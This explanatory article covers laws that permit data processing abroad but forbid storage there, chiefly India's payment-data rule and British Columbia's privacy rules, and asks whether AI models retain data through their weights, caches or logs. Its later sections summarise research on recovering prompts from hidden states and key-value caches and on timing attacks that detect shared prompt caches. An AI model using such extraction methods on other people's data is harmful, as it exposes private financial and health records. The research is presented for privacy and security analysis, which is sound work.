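# Laws that let data be processed abroad but not stored there, and AI models that memorize data

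## What is the difference between storing data and processing it, and why do laws draw it?

Data localization is a legal requirement to store or process data inside a particular country. Governments apply it to bank records, health files, telephone logs, company accounts and many other kinds of data. Some of these laws let a company send data to another country for processing, as long as nobody keeps the data there. Legislators who write such laws assume that processing ends and leaves nothing behind. That is a fair assumption for a payroll program. Artificial intelligence (AI) models complicate it, because training a model on data changes the model, and people who query it afterwards can sometimes extract parts of the data.

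### Storage, processing, transfer and remote access

Storing data means keeping it in a form that lets someone retrieve it later, as a hospital does when it keeps patients' records on its own servers. Processing means any operation on data, such as sorting the records, translating them or computing a risk score. Sending a file to a laboratory in another country is a transfer. If a specialist in that country logs in and reads the file while it stays on the hospital's servers, that is remote access, and laws differ on whether it also counts as a transfer.

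Most laws that forbid storing data abroad do not define storage, and the word's ordinary meaning is imprecise. A computer must hold data in memory to process it, if only for milliseconds. Read literally, a ban on storage abroad would therefore also ban processing abroad, making permission to process data there meaningless. Such a law makes sense only if data can be held too briefly, or in a form too hard to retrieve it from, to count as stored.

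European Union law treats storage as a form of processing. Article 4(2) of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) defines processing as any operation on personal data and includes storage among its examples, which range from collection to destruction. A company that keeps a customer file on a disk and never opens it is therefore processing that file. The everyday distinction still appears in places. Article 4(3) deals with marking "stored personal data" to limit their future processing, in which case storage continues while other operations stop.

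Other legal texts mention storage and processing together. The trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom bars each party from prohibiting "the storage or processing" of data in the other's territory. New Brunswick, in Canada, requires its public bodies to ensure that personal health information is "stored only in Canada and accessed only in Canada", with exceptions for consent, payments and some disclosures. The distinction matters mainly when a statute permits one and forbids the other, because whether an activity is legal then depends on which of the two it is.

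Transfer is no better defined. The GDPR restricts transfers to countries outside the EU without saying what a transfer is, so the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, supplied a test. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), a transfer takes place when three conditions hold together:

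- the GDPR covers the exporter's processing of the data;
- the exporter sends the data, or otherwise makes them available, to another organisation that handles personal data;
- that other organisation is in a country outside the EU.

Granting access rights to an account or handing over the password to a file can count as a transfer. Remote access from abroad counts even if the data only appear on a screen during technical support. But a customer in Rome who types an address into a foreign shop's website makes no transfer, because the address goes directly to the shop without passing through an exporter. China's 2022 rules on outbound transfers similarly cover viewing, retrieving or downloading data from abroad, as well as sending data abroad. Under definitions like these, a company gains little by arguing that its foreign contractor looked at the data but kept none of them.

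### How the OECD sorts localization laws

Trade researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) classify these laws in *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023). They count only explicit requirements to store or process data at home. They leave out privacy rules that merely make export harder, although other writers include them. They use three categories, plus a "Category 0" for laws that regulate access to data but not its location.

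| Category | Duty at home | What the law allows abroad | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give the authorities access; no duty on location | Storage and processing | Denmark's Bookkeeping Act, as of 2015 |
| 1 | Keep a copy | Storage and processing | United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006, for accounting records |
| 2 | Store and process | Transfer or access on conditions that the law sets out | Australia's act on electronic health records |
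| 3 | Store and process | Nothing, or only what an authority approves case by case | Indonesia's Regulation 71 of 2019 |

By early 2023 there were 96 measures in Categories 1 to 3, in 40 countries. About half dated from 2015 or later, and more than two-thirds belonged to Category 3. *A preliminary mapping of data localisation measures* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Casalini and Porras, 2022) found 92 measures in 39 countries for 2021. Countries outside the OECD are generally stricter, with 91% of their measures combining local storage with a ban on transfer, compared with 35% in member countries. Category 2 measures are rare, and both examples that Del Giovane and colleagues describe concern health records. They count access-only laws separately, and found 12 by 2022, most of them in OECD countries.

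The more recent *Global Trends in Digital Trade Policies and Practices* (Ferracane, González Ugarte and Rogaler, 2025) uses different categories and reports larger numbers, covering 146 countries as of 2023. It lists 106 requirements to process data locally, including outright bans on transfer, and 44 requirements to store a copy in the country. A further 18 laws require companies to use or build particular data centres or servers in the country. Another 141 regimes allow transfers on conditions, often similar to the GDPR's, and the OECD's researchers would not count most of these as localization.

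Neither count separates out the laws that matter most for AI models, which are local-only storage rules. These rules forbid keeping the data in any other country, so it matters whether a model abroad has retained some of it. A local-copy rule only requires a company to keep one copy at home. Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues describe it as applying "without prohibiting storage or processing in other countries", so the company complies by making an extra copy, whatever its computers abroad retain.

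Many rules that require data to be stored only at home also ban processing it abroad, and in those cases the distinction between storage and processing matters little. The OECD observed in a 2025 study with the World Trade Organization that a general duty to store and process data at home amounts to a complete ban on transfer. The distinction becomes decisive when a government forbids storage abroad but allows processing there, as India's central bank does for payment data and as British Columbia did for a time for public bodies' records. The OECD's scheme has no category for that combination. Del Giovane and colleagues put India's payment rule in Category 3, along with Indonesia's requirement to manage, process and store data at home.

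### What governments want from localization

According to Del Giovane and colleagues, governments give five main reasons for these laws: privacy, access for regulators, national security, data security and the growth of domestic industry. A government may cite one reason, such as cybersecurity, when it mainly wants to protect local firms. A ban on foreign storage can serve some of these aims better than others, because some depend on where the data are stored and others on who can read them.

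Rules meant to give supervisors access to data are mostly concerned with whether officials can read it. Storing the data at home is only a means to that end. It is convenient for a tax office inspecting a firm's books, because officials can demand the books or seize the server without the help of a foreign court. From 2006, Denmark required firms to store their accounts in the country, with conditions for keeping them abroad. It had dropped that requirement by 2015, and the new text let firms keep their accounts anywhere if they could produce them in Denmark at any time and kept any necessary passwords there. Brazil's central bank took a comparable approach in 2021. It lets banks use foreign cloud services if, among other conditions, it has an agreement to exchange information with the supervisors of the country concerned. A foreign processor that secretly kept some of the data would not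 defeat the purpose of either arrangement.

Protection from foreign seizure and surveillance also depends on who can read the data, but here the aim is to keep foreign authorities from reading it. Keeping a local copy doesn't help if there is another copy abroad. One reason the EDPB gives for controlling transfers is that some countries let their authorities access personal data beyond what is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. It adds that this risk can arise even when data leave the EU without a "transfer" in the legal sense. A ban on foreign storage reduces the risk, because police who search a disk after processing ends won't find the data there. It cannot remove the risk, because a foreign state may intercept data during processing or order a company on its territory to log in to servers elsewhere. Encryption can matter more than location, because a foreign reader can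 learn very little from encrypted records, even those held abroad, if the key never leaves the home country.

The power to enforce deletion belongs under privacy, and the OECD's researchers do not list it as a separate aim. It does depend on where the data are stored. At home, a regulator can order a company to erase a record and send inspectors to check. Abroad that is harder, and Byrne Wallace Shields' *What is a personal data transfer*, a law firm's commentary on the EDPB's guidelines, mentions the difficulty of enforcement among the gaps in protection. A law that permits processing abroad but no storage makes foreign deletion orders unnecessary, since nothing should remain there to delete. If some data do remain, the regulator has the enforcement problem the law was meant to avoid, and may not know that the data are there.

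Domestic industry depends on where machines and jobs are, and hardly at all on who can read the data. A ban on foreign storage brings business to local data centres, while permission to process abroad lets the more skilled work go elsewhere. Governments have a reason to accept that compromise, because strict localization is expensive. In a 2022 questionnaire by the OECD and the World Trade Organization, with 85 full responses, businesses expected their data management costs to rise by about 16% under local storage alone and by about 55% if transfers were also banned. These figures are perceptions of the companies that bear the costs, and the higher one assumes a 500% increase for any firm that said it would cease operating.

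Economic modelling supports the same conclusion. *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (Andrenelli, Bekkers and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if all economies required local storage and banned transfers in every sector, real GDP would fall by 4.63% and real exports by 8.49%. If they required local storage but let data flow freely, GDP would barely change. Economic costs also seem to have some influence on policy. *Data Sovereignty* (Balcázar, Ferracane and Weymouth, 2026), which covers more than 150 countries from 2005 to 2024, finds fewer strict localization measures in countries with a comparative advantage in digitally delivered services, especially where the government is more accountable to the public.

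Protection against hackers is a popular argument for localization laws, but there is little evidence for it. *Geopolitics spurs data localisation* (Hanif, 2026) reported that 253 cyberattacks in 2026 had pushed Pakistan's government to bring home data held overseas. Yet a study by William Akoto, Samantha Bradshaw and Trey Herr, summarised in American University's *Do data localization policies really improve cybersecurity outcomes* (2026), compared countries with and without localization laws and found no discernible effect on the likelihood of breaches. Countries under heavier attack may legislate sooner, which would make a real benefit harder to detect, but the result doesn't support the claim that keeping a server at home makes it safer. Keeping all data in one country also concentrates physical risk. When drone strikes hit Amazon's data centres in West Asia in March 2026, airports froze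 and the stock market shut, according to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*.

### How a language model is trained and run

A language model is a program that takes some text and computes what is likely to come next. Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represent each token by numbers. The model performs a long series of calculations on those numbers, mostly multiplications and additions. The values it multiplies by and adds are called weights, or parameters, and large models have many billions of them. The weights are stored on disk as an ordinary file. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes. Anyone who has the file can copy it or send it to another country.

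The weights start out random, so the model's first predictions are random too. During training, software feeds the model a passage and checks how much probability the model gave to each token that came next. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have increased that probability, and moves the weight a little in that direction. Developers repeat this step over trillions of tokens. In symbols, training reduces the sum of −log *p*(token | preceding tokens) over the whole training text, where *p* is the probability the model assigned.

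Most of the improvement comes from patterns that many texts share, such as grammar, common facts and the usual structure of a letter or contract. But the sum for any single passage is lowest when the model predicts every token with certainty, which means it can recite the passage. The procedure can therefore also reward storing a passage word for word, and it does not distinguish between general patterns and particular passages. Each passage makes small changes to a great many weights, which other passages also change, so no weight belongs to a single document, and an engineer who opens the file finds no record to look up or delete.

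Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on an existing model with a smaller and usually private dataset, such as a bank's correspondence with its customers. It produces either new weights or a small file of adjustments to the old ones. The result stays on the computers where the training ran until someone moves or deletes it.

Inference means running the finished model. The model uses the user's text, the prompt, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The weights do not change during this process. As far as the weights are concerned, inference therefore fits legislators' idea of processing that leaves nothing behind, although the provider's computers may keep the prompt elsewhere. Training and fine-tuning do not fit that idea, because their purpose is to change the weights.

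A model has memorized particular training data when its weights encode the data in a way that lets the model reproduce them. Extraction is getting memorized data out of a model through its outputs. Machine unlearning is changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. It is the closest thing to deletion short of retraining the model without those data.

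## Which laws allow processing abroad but forbid storage there?

India's central bank and the Canadian province of British Columbia have written rules that let data leave the country for processing but not for storage. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) introduced its rule for payment data in 2018. British Columbia's rule covered personal information held by local governments, health authorities and other public bodies. It applied from October 2019 until the province rewrote its privacy act in 2021.

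### India's rule on payment data

The Indian rule began as a short letter to banks and payment companies, *Storage of Payment System Data*, dated 6 April 2018. In it, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, ordered all payment system operators to store all data relating to their systems "only in India" and gave them six months to comply. RBI explained that some operators were not storing payment data in India, and that it needed "unfettered supervisory access" to the data, including data held by vendors and intermediaries.

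That reason doesn't fully explain the word "only", because supervisors could inspect a complete copy in India even if another copy existed abroad. RBI may have wanted to avoid copies on foreign vendors' servers that it could not easily examine, but it does not make that argument in the letter. An operator that keeps one full copy in Mumbai and another in Singapore breaks the rule.

The letter left open whether companies could still process payments abroad. Operators asked, and RBI answered on 26 June 2019 in a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) with the same title as the directive, RBI's *Storage of Payment System Data*. It defines payment data broadly, as the end-to-end details of a transaction and any information that a company gathers, transmits or processes as part of a payment message. The examples fall into four groups:

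- customer data, such as name, mobile number, email address, tax number and Aadhaar number (India's national identity number);
- account details of the customer and the beneficiary;
- credentials, such as PINs, passwords and one-time codes;
- transaction data, such as the reference, time, amount and the systems that sent and received the payment.

The time, amount and reference number of a payment are payment data, as is the customer's name, so a company cannot avoid the rule by deleting the name from a record.

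The rule binds all banks operating in India and every company RBI has authorised to run a payment system. It also covers transactions that pass through their payment gateways, service providers and other vendors, but the authorised operator is responsible for compliance. An American software company that handles payment data for an Indian operator therefore has no direct duty to RBI under the rule, but if the company keeps the data, the Indian operator is in breach.

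RBI states that there is "no bar" on operators processing payment transactions outside India. Afterwards, they must delete the data from the foreign systems and bring them back to India within one business day or 24 hours of payment processing, whichever is earlier. The limit is therefore never longer than 24 hours, even over a weekend. If a server in Ireland processes a payment at 6 p.m. Indian time on a Friday, the data must be deleted from it by 6 p.m. on Saturday.

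RBI does not define storage, but this deletion deadline partly serves as a definition. RBI treats holding the data on a foreign computer for up to a day, whether on disk or in memory, as part of processing. The deadline is easy to apply to an ordinary database, where an engineer can schedule the deletion and check that it happened.

The deadline applies even when a company has a good business reason to keep the data longer. Card customers can dispute a payment long after making it, and if they succeed, the bank reverses the payment (a chargeback). Operators asked whether they could keep data abroad until the dispute period ended. RBI refused and told them to delete the data on time and fetch them from India when a dispute required it. For settlement, the step in which banks pay each other, RBI allows processing abroad only in "near real time", again with storage only in India.

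Payments that cross a border are the main exception. The 2018 letter allowed companies to store data on the "foreign leg" of a transaction in the foreign country as well. The FAQ also lets them store a copy of the domestic part abroad. So when an Indian cardholder pays a shop in London, the rule works as a local-copy rule, which requires the data to be stored in India but allows them to be stored in Britain too. Foreign banks that already had permission to store banking data abroad may continue to do so, except for domestic payments. With RBI's approval, operators may also share payment data with foreign regulators that want them.

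### Audits and enforcement

RBI checks compliance through auditors. The 2018 directive required each operator to submit a report by an auditor approved by CERT-In, India's national cybersecurity agency, and to have its board approve the report first. According to RBI, the audit should cover data storage, database maintenance, backup restoration and data security, among other things. Such an audit is better suited to finding copies of a customer table than to finding an account number in a model's weights, where no database entry corresponds to it.

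RBI enforced the rule against three card companies in 2021. On 23 April, it announced that American Express and Diners Club had failed to comply and could not sign up new domestic customers from 1 May (RBI, 2021). In July, it also barred Mastercard from signing up new domestic customers, saying the company was still in breach after "considerable time and adequate opportunities" (RBI, *Reserve Bank of India takes supervisory action on Mastercard Asia / Pacific*, 2021). Existing customers of all three companies could continue to use their cards.

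| Company | Ban on new customers began | Ban ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners Club | 1 May 2021 | 9 November 2021 | About 6 months |
| Mastercard | 22 July 2021 | 16 June 2022 | Almost 11 months |
| American Express | 1 May 2021 | 24 August 2022 | Almost 16 months |

RBI cited "satisfactory compliance" when it lifted the bans on Diners Club in RBI (2021), on Mastercard in RBI's *Reserve Bank of India lifts the business restrictions imposed on Mastercard Asia* (2022) and finally on American Express in RBI's *Reserve Bank of India lifts the business restrictions imposed on American Express* (2022). The announcements do not disclose which data the companies had kept abroad or what they did to satisfy RBI. They show that RBI will bar a global card network from new business over where it stores data, but they do not specify whether a cache, a log or a trained model counts as storage.

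### British Columbia's exception for processing

British Columbia started with a stricter rule. In 2004 it amended its Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act to prohibit public bodies, with some exceptions, from letting anyone store personal information outside Canada or access it from there. According to *Privacy and FOI Update* (Loukidelis and Plato, 2019), a briefing by a local law firm, public bodies and the companies serving them faced large fines for violations and had to report any foreign demand for disclosure. The reporting requirement suggests that the province was worried about foreign authorities obtaining the data.

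The ban on access stopped foreign manufacturers from logging in to repair medical imaging equipment in hospitals, so the province added an exception for temporary remote access for maintenance. Cloud software such as Microsoft Office 365 was harder to accommodate, because it may send data through computers in several countries in normal operation. After several failed attempts at reform, an amendment apparently meant to make such services usable came into force on 31 October 2019.

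As Loukidelis and Plato summarise it, the amendment let a public body disclose personal information outside Canada if it met all of these conditions:

- the disclosure was necessary for processing the information;
- no individual intentionally accessed the information during processing;
- the processing did not result in storage of personal information outside Canada, except for metadata;
- access was temporary and lasted only for the minimum time needed to complete the processing.

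The act did not define metadata, which are data about data, such as the time at which someone opened a document. A separate provision allowed public bodies to disclose metadata about a person's use of an electronic system, but required them to remove or destroy identifying details where practicable. They also had to prohibit service providers from using or disclosing any metadata that could still identify someone without permission. The legislators evidently knew that computers leave traces of their work, and they made an exception for metadata.

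The Indian rule has no equivalent of the condition on human access, which distinguishes between a machine handling a file and a person reading it. Using a language model to summarise a patient's letter would meet the condition as long as no employee of the provider opened the letter, for instance to check for misuse of the service. If an employee deliberately opened it, the exception would no longer apply, even if they deleted the letter immediately.

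CBABC's *Section 22 of the Miscellaneous Statutes Amendment Act (No. 2) (Bill 35)* (2019), a letter to the government from a section of privacy lawyers in the British Columbia branch of the Canadian Bar Association, supported the change but called it too narrow because public bodies still could not store data abroad. The lawyers wrote that only a handful of the largest cloud companies could afford to build data centres in Canada, so public bodies would pay more, have less choice and sometimes forgo services with better security. They also doubted that a server in Canada was beyond the reach of foreign governments if a foreign company ran it. They proposed that public bodies assess each case by the sensitivity of the data, the destination country and the safeguards.

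### What survives of British Columbia's rule

Since 2021, British Columbia has let public bodies disclose personal information outside Canada if they follow the regulations, according to Government of British Columbia's *Section 33.1*, a page of the official manual on the act. The main regulation, Government of British Columbia's *Personal Information Disclosure for Storage Outside of Canada Regulation* (2021), requires a public body to carry out an assessment for any program, project or system in which it discloses sensitive personal information "to be stored outside of Canada". Programs that already existed are exempt, and so is information that the law requires to be public. Storage abroad is therefore legal, and data that are not sensitive do not require this extra assessment.

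The processing exception remains in a weaker form. The Government of British Columbia's *Section 33* reproduces the current text, which allows disclosure that is necessary for processing if no individual intentionally accesses the information and "any processing done outside of Canada is temporary". The text no longer bars resulting storage or limits the time to the minimum. The provision is one of more than twenty grounds for disclosure, so a public body that fails to meet its conditions can rely on another ground, such as using the data for the purpose for which it collected them.

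The change of wording matters a good deal for AI models. Suppose a health authority sends patients' letters to a foreign company to fine-tune a model, and the company deletes the letters when training finishes. The processing was temporary, so it appears to satisfy the current condition even if the model's weights now encode some of the letters. Under the 2019 text, the condition was that processing must not result in storage abroad, and a model that had memorized a letter could have breached it.

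It is unclear whether the 2021 regulation would cover the same case. It applies to information that a public body discloses "to be stored" abroad, but the health authority disclosed the letters to improve a model. If the model memorized them by accident, the health authority could argue that it never disclosed them for storage. A regulator could reply that some memorization is a predictable result of fine-tuning, and that the health authority should have assessed it beforehand.

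### The conditions in common

The table compares the three versions.

| | India: payment data | British Columbia: 2019 exception | British Columbia: current processing ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for sending data abroad | The operator wants to process them there | Disclosure is necessary for processing | Disclosure is necessary for processing |
| Time limit | 24 hours or one business day, whichever is earlier | Minimum time needed | Processing must be temporary |
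| What may remain abroad | Nothing, except for cross-border payments | Metadata | No express limit |
| Human access | No condition | None that is intentional | None that is intentional |

Under both the Indian rule and British Columbia's 2019 exception, data may go abroad for processing and stay there briefly, but nothing of substance may remain afterwards. Only British Columbia also required the disclosure to be necessary, so a hospital there might have had to explain why it could not use a comparable service at home. An Indian operator can choose a foreign processor because it is cheaper.

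The two time limits can lead to opposite results. A language model typically answers a question in seconds or minutes. A provider that then keeps the question for twelve hours meets India's deadline but would have exceeded the minimum time under British Columbia's 2019 text. A training run that takes a week misses India's deadline by six days, but a week might well be the minimum time that training needs.

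Both rules assume that someone can delete the input and keep the result. This works for a payment switch, which receives a message, checks the account, returns an approval and needs nothing from that message to handle the next one. After a model is trained, deleting the input may not be enough, because the weights can still encode it. Neither rule specifies how much of the original data a result can contain before keeping the result counts as storing the data.

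RBI's purpose is supervisory access, which a few account numbers left in a foreign model would do little to impair, whereas British Columbia seems to have feared leftover data itself. Yet the Indian text is the stricter of the two as written, since it has no exception even for metadata.

### Laws that draw the line elsewhere

Some laws restrict access as well as storage, so they allow little foreign processing. New Brunswick's rule for health information in its public bodies does this, as did British Columbia's before 2019. Under such a rule, a hospital should not send its data to a foreign computer, even with a promise that the model there will not retain them. Australia's conditional rule for electronic health records allows slightly more foreign processing.

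CBABC reported in 2019 that a public body in Nova Scotia could authorise both storage and access outside Canada, but had to report the decision to the Minister of Justice and explain why it was necessary. The public body had to give this justification in advance, but did not have to prove that the foreign processor kept nothing, so a model that memorized data would not automatically put the public body in breach.

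India's rules are much looser outside finance. In *Data localisation is not a binary question*, a lawyer's guide for companies in other sectors, Tampi (2026) explains that they may generally host personal and business data overseas, subject to specific laws, contracts and government directions. Under the rules on sensitive personal data, a transfer abroad is legal if the recipient maintains the same standard of protection and either a contract makes the transfer necessary or the person has consented. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 also permits transfers broadly, though the government can impose restrictions. An Indian shop could therefore send a complaint about a late parcel to a language model hosted abroad and let the provider keep it, subject to conditions that don't include deletion within a day.

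### What the regulators have said about AI

RBI has acknowledged the problem but has not resolved it. In August 2025, it published a report in which a committee on AI in finance warned that using AI "could conflict with data localisation requirements", especially where companies rely on cloud services and outside providers (RBI, 2025). The report's chapter on risks does not explain which uses would conflict with them. The chapter also describes attacks in which someone questions a model to reconstruct financial profiles or credit histories in its training data. The committee lists this as a cybersecurity risk but does not discuss whether a model that can reveal a customer's credit history is storing it.

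The committee also observed that data a company has to decrypt for processing are briefly exposed to attackers who can read a computer's memory. Even a very short stay abroad therefore carries some risk. It further noted that financial companies often have little insight into their vendors' internal controls, and even less into those of the vendors' subcontractors. An operator may therefore sincerely promise RBI that its data have been deleted from foreign systems without being able to verify it.

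More recent rules do not settle the matter either. On 5 November 2026, RBI issued a cybersecurity rulebook for payment operators that are not banks. *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities* (Kawale, 2026) reports that the rulebook requires annual system audits and notice of cyber incidents within six hours. Operators must also obtain the source code of critical applications bought from vendors, or arrange for a third party to hold it. Source code can show whether a program logs its input, but not what a language model has memorized, because that is in the model's weights.

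On 3 December 2026 RBI followed with principles for managing model risk, including risk from outside providers' AI systems. Financial companies remain accountable for the results of such systems and should arrange independent validation even if the provider supplies its own certificate. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* mentions no rules on where data are stored, but notes that RBI may add further requirements for AI. The guidance covers banks, lenders and credit information companies. EconoTimes does not list non-bank payment operators among the companies covered.

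British Columbia's guidance is no more specific. The manual pages on disclosure (last updated in 2022) and on disclosure outside Canada (last updated in 2024) quote the statutory conditions but do not apply them to AI models. The province has less need to do so now that it permits storage abroad.

### A disputed payment sent to a model in the United States

Suppose RBI has authorised an Indian payment company as an operator. A customer in Pune complains to the company that they did not authorise a payment of 18,400 rupees, made three weeks earlier to an online electronics shop in Delhi. The company's file contains the customer's name, mobile number and account details, the transaction reference, the time and amount of the payment, the complaint and the shop's reply. The file is 1,000 tokens long, or roughly 750 words of English. The company's software sends it to a language model hosted in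 the United States, with a prompt about whether to refund the money, and receives an answer a few seconds later.

Most of the file is payment data under RBI's definition. The complaint and the shop's reply are less certain, because they were written after the payment and were never part of the payment message. But they probably repeat the amount and the date, so separating them from the rest would achieve little. The exception for cross-border payments is unlikely to apply, because the customer, the shop and the payment are all in India. Examining a domestic payment on an American computer does not give it a foreign leg.

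Whether the company may send the file abroad at all depends on how one reads RBI's answer about disputes. In its FAQ, RBI allows operators to process payment transactions abroad and says that, for related work such as chargebacks, they can access the data "from India where it is stored". This could mean that a system in another country may fetch the file from India, use it and discard it. A stricter reading is that the permission covers the payment itself, and that dispute work should take place in India. The first reading seems more natural, because operators were asking about work abroad and RBI told them to fetch the data when they needed it.

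The deletion deadline is also difficult to apply. RBI counts the 24 hours from payment processing, which in this case ended three weeks ago. On a literal reading, the deadline had passed before the company sent the file, so the American computers may keep it only as long as they need it to produce the answer. A more lenient reading would start a new 24-hour period when the model finishes. That would fit the deadline's purpose, but the FAQ does not provide for it. A cautious company would want the provider to keep nothing after returning the answer, including the answer itself, which may contain payment data if it repeats the customer's name or the amount.

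Under British Columbia's 2019 conditions, a hospital sending a file of the same length abroad would have had to show that doing so was necessary, which would have been hard if a similar model was available in a Canadian data centre. It would also have needed an assurance that the provider's staff would not read the file. But the provider could have kept a record that someone at the hospital used the model at 10:42 that morning, since that is metadata.

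In the Indian case, a contract promising deletion would not protect the company if the provider kept the data, because RBI holds the authorised operator responsible for its vendors. The company therefore has to find out whether the provider logs the 1,000 tokens, keeps the intermediate results of the calculation, or later uses the file to train another model.

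## What stays abroad after a model answers a query?

Answering a question does not change a language model's weights, but the customer's file may remain on the provider's computers in working memory, in a cache that speeds up later requests, or in logs that help the provider catch misuse. It can stay there from a few seconds to two years, depending on the provider, the model and the contract.

### From the customer's file to the answer

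Suppose the Indian payment company puts 600 tokens of instructions, mostly its refund policy, in front of the customer's 1,000-token file. It sends this text over an encrypted connection, and a computer at the American provider decrypts it. Software then replaces each of the 1,600 tokens with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Anyone with the vocabulary can reverse this step, so the list of numbers still contains the customer's file.

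The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published, every vector has 8,192 entries. The vectors go through 80 layers, and each layer adjusts each token's vector based on the text before it. A hidden state is the vector that a layer produces for a token.

Tokens influence one another through a step called attention. For each token, the layer computes three shorter vectors, known as the query, the key and the value. It compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* up to that point, and assigns each of them a share:

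*a*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₜ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₜ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key, and the sum runs over all tokens *t* up to *i*, so the shares add up to 1. The layer then adds up the values of those tokens, each weighted by its share. For instance, when the model processes the question about a refund, a large share might go to the shop's statement that it delivered the goods.

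After the last layer, the model calculates the probabilities for the next token from the final hidden state. Each new token takes another pass through the layers. Because the keys and values of earlier tokens don't depend on later ones, the software saves them in a key-value cache and computes only those of the newest token in each pass.

The software never writes to the weights during this sequence, because inference omits the training step that adjusts them. An engineer could check this by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for the weights before and after a million queries and confirming that the two match. Microsoft accordingly describes the models it hosts as "stateless". A prompt can affect the weights only if the provider saves it and later trains a model on it.

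### The size of the cache

The key-value cache is much larger than the text it comes from. Its size in bytes is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Heads are parallel versions of the attention step within a layer, and the head dimension is the number of entries in each key. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and usually stores each number in 2 bytes. That makes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 328 megabytes for the 1,000 tokens of the customer's file. As plain text, the same file takes about 4,500 bytes.

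Because the cache is large and fast memory is scarce, providers have a reason to discard it as soon as the answer is complete. But recomputing a cache this large takes a lot of processing, and many requests begin with the same instructions or continue an earlier conversation. Providers therefore often keep the cache for a while and reuse it if another request starts with the same text, a practice called prompt caching. OpenAI discounts reused input by up to 95%.

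A reusable passage has to start at the prompt's first token, because each key and value depends on everything before it. Microsoft caches only passages of at least 1,024 tokens, as does OpenAI for its newer models. The customer's file alone would be slightly too short, but the refund policy in front of it makes the prompt long enough.

### Recovering the prompt from intermediate values

A cache contains no readable words. Whether it stores the customer's file depends on whether someone could get the words back.

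Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state. The distance between the hidden states of two prompts is a very smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only on a vanishingly thin set of weights. The paper gives an example of weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first case. Developers start training from random weights, which have zero probability of being in the thin set, and ordinary training does not move the weights into it.

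The proof treats weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for different prompts that produce the same hidden state. They compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar hidden states, added every word in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none. They also found none when they rounded the weights to as little as 4 bits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theoretical result from hidden states to the probabilities that a model outputs.

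*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that even a unique answer can be hard to compute efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that needs the model's weights and one layer's hidden states at every position. With GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in 28 seconds on average. With a rounded version of Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered 10-token prompts perfectly in about nine minutes each. At that pace, a 1,000-token file would take around 15 hours on one processor, and probably longer, since later tokens require more calculation. That delay would hardly stop someone who wants a particular file.

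Providers cache keys and values rather than hidden states, and in many current models these are too compressed for anyone to reverse the calculation directly. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, instead ran candidate words through their own copy of the model and compared the results with the cache. They tested this method on 1,000 real conversations, using models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The table shows results for the strongest version of the method, which uses prior measurements of the model. A score of 1 means the recovered text has the same meaning as the original.

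| Weights available to the attacker | Cache from the first layer | From a middle layer | From the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model (five models tested) | 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The public model from which someone fine-tuned the target | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| A different model | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Without those measurements, the scores for the five models ranged from 0.45 to 0.92. Luo and colleagues also had the model restate the contents of a captured cache, and its restatements conveyed the gist but seldom the exact words. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers also rebuilt a longer text, a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens, from a middle layer of a Llama 3 model, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100.

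These results depend on the attacker having both the cache and suitable weights. Someone who steals only the cache of a secret model learns almost nothing, but the provider has both, and so would a foreign authority that could compel the provider's help. Encryption does not change this much. Luo and colleagues report that services almost always leave the cache unencrypted because encryption would slow them down. OpenAI states that it may store its cached keys and values in encrypted form, which protects them if a disk is stolen, but OpenAI must be able to decrypt the cache to reuse it. Luo and colleagues propose scrambling the cache with secret matrices instead. This reduced the output of their own attacks to noise and mostly added less than 1% to response times, but the method is reversible by design, so whoever holds the secrets can still recover the contents.

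Providers tend to distinguish between keeping a cache and storing the prompt. OpenAI emphasises that its cache holds keys and values "rather than the original prompt text". Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that prompts and outputs "are not stored" with prompt caching, while the cache and certain hashes remain in memory. Nikolaou and colleagues reject this distinction. They call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that the same data-protection duties should apply to them. Their view is better if storing data means keeping it in a retrievable form, at least when the party holding the cache also holds the model.

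### Caches shared between customers

Other customers may also be able to learn something from a cache without seeing it, because a provider answers faster when it can reuse one. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used this difference in speed to test 17 providers for caching in September and October 2024. For each service, they timed 250 responses to prompts that began like one they had recently sent and 250 responses to random prompts. If the first group was faster by far more than chance would explain, the provider was caching.

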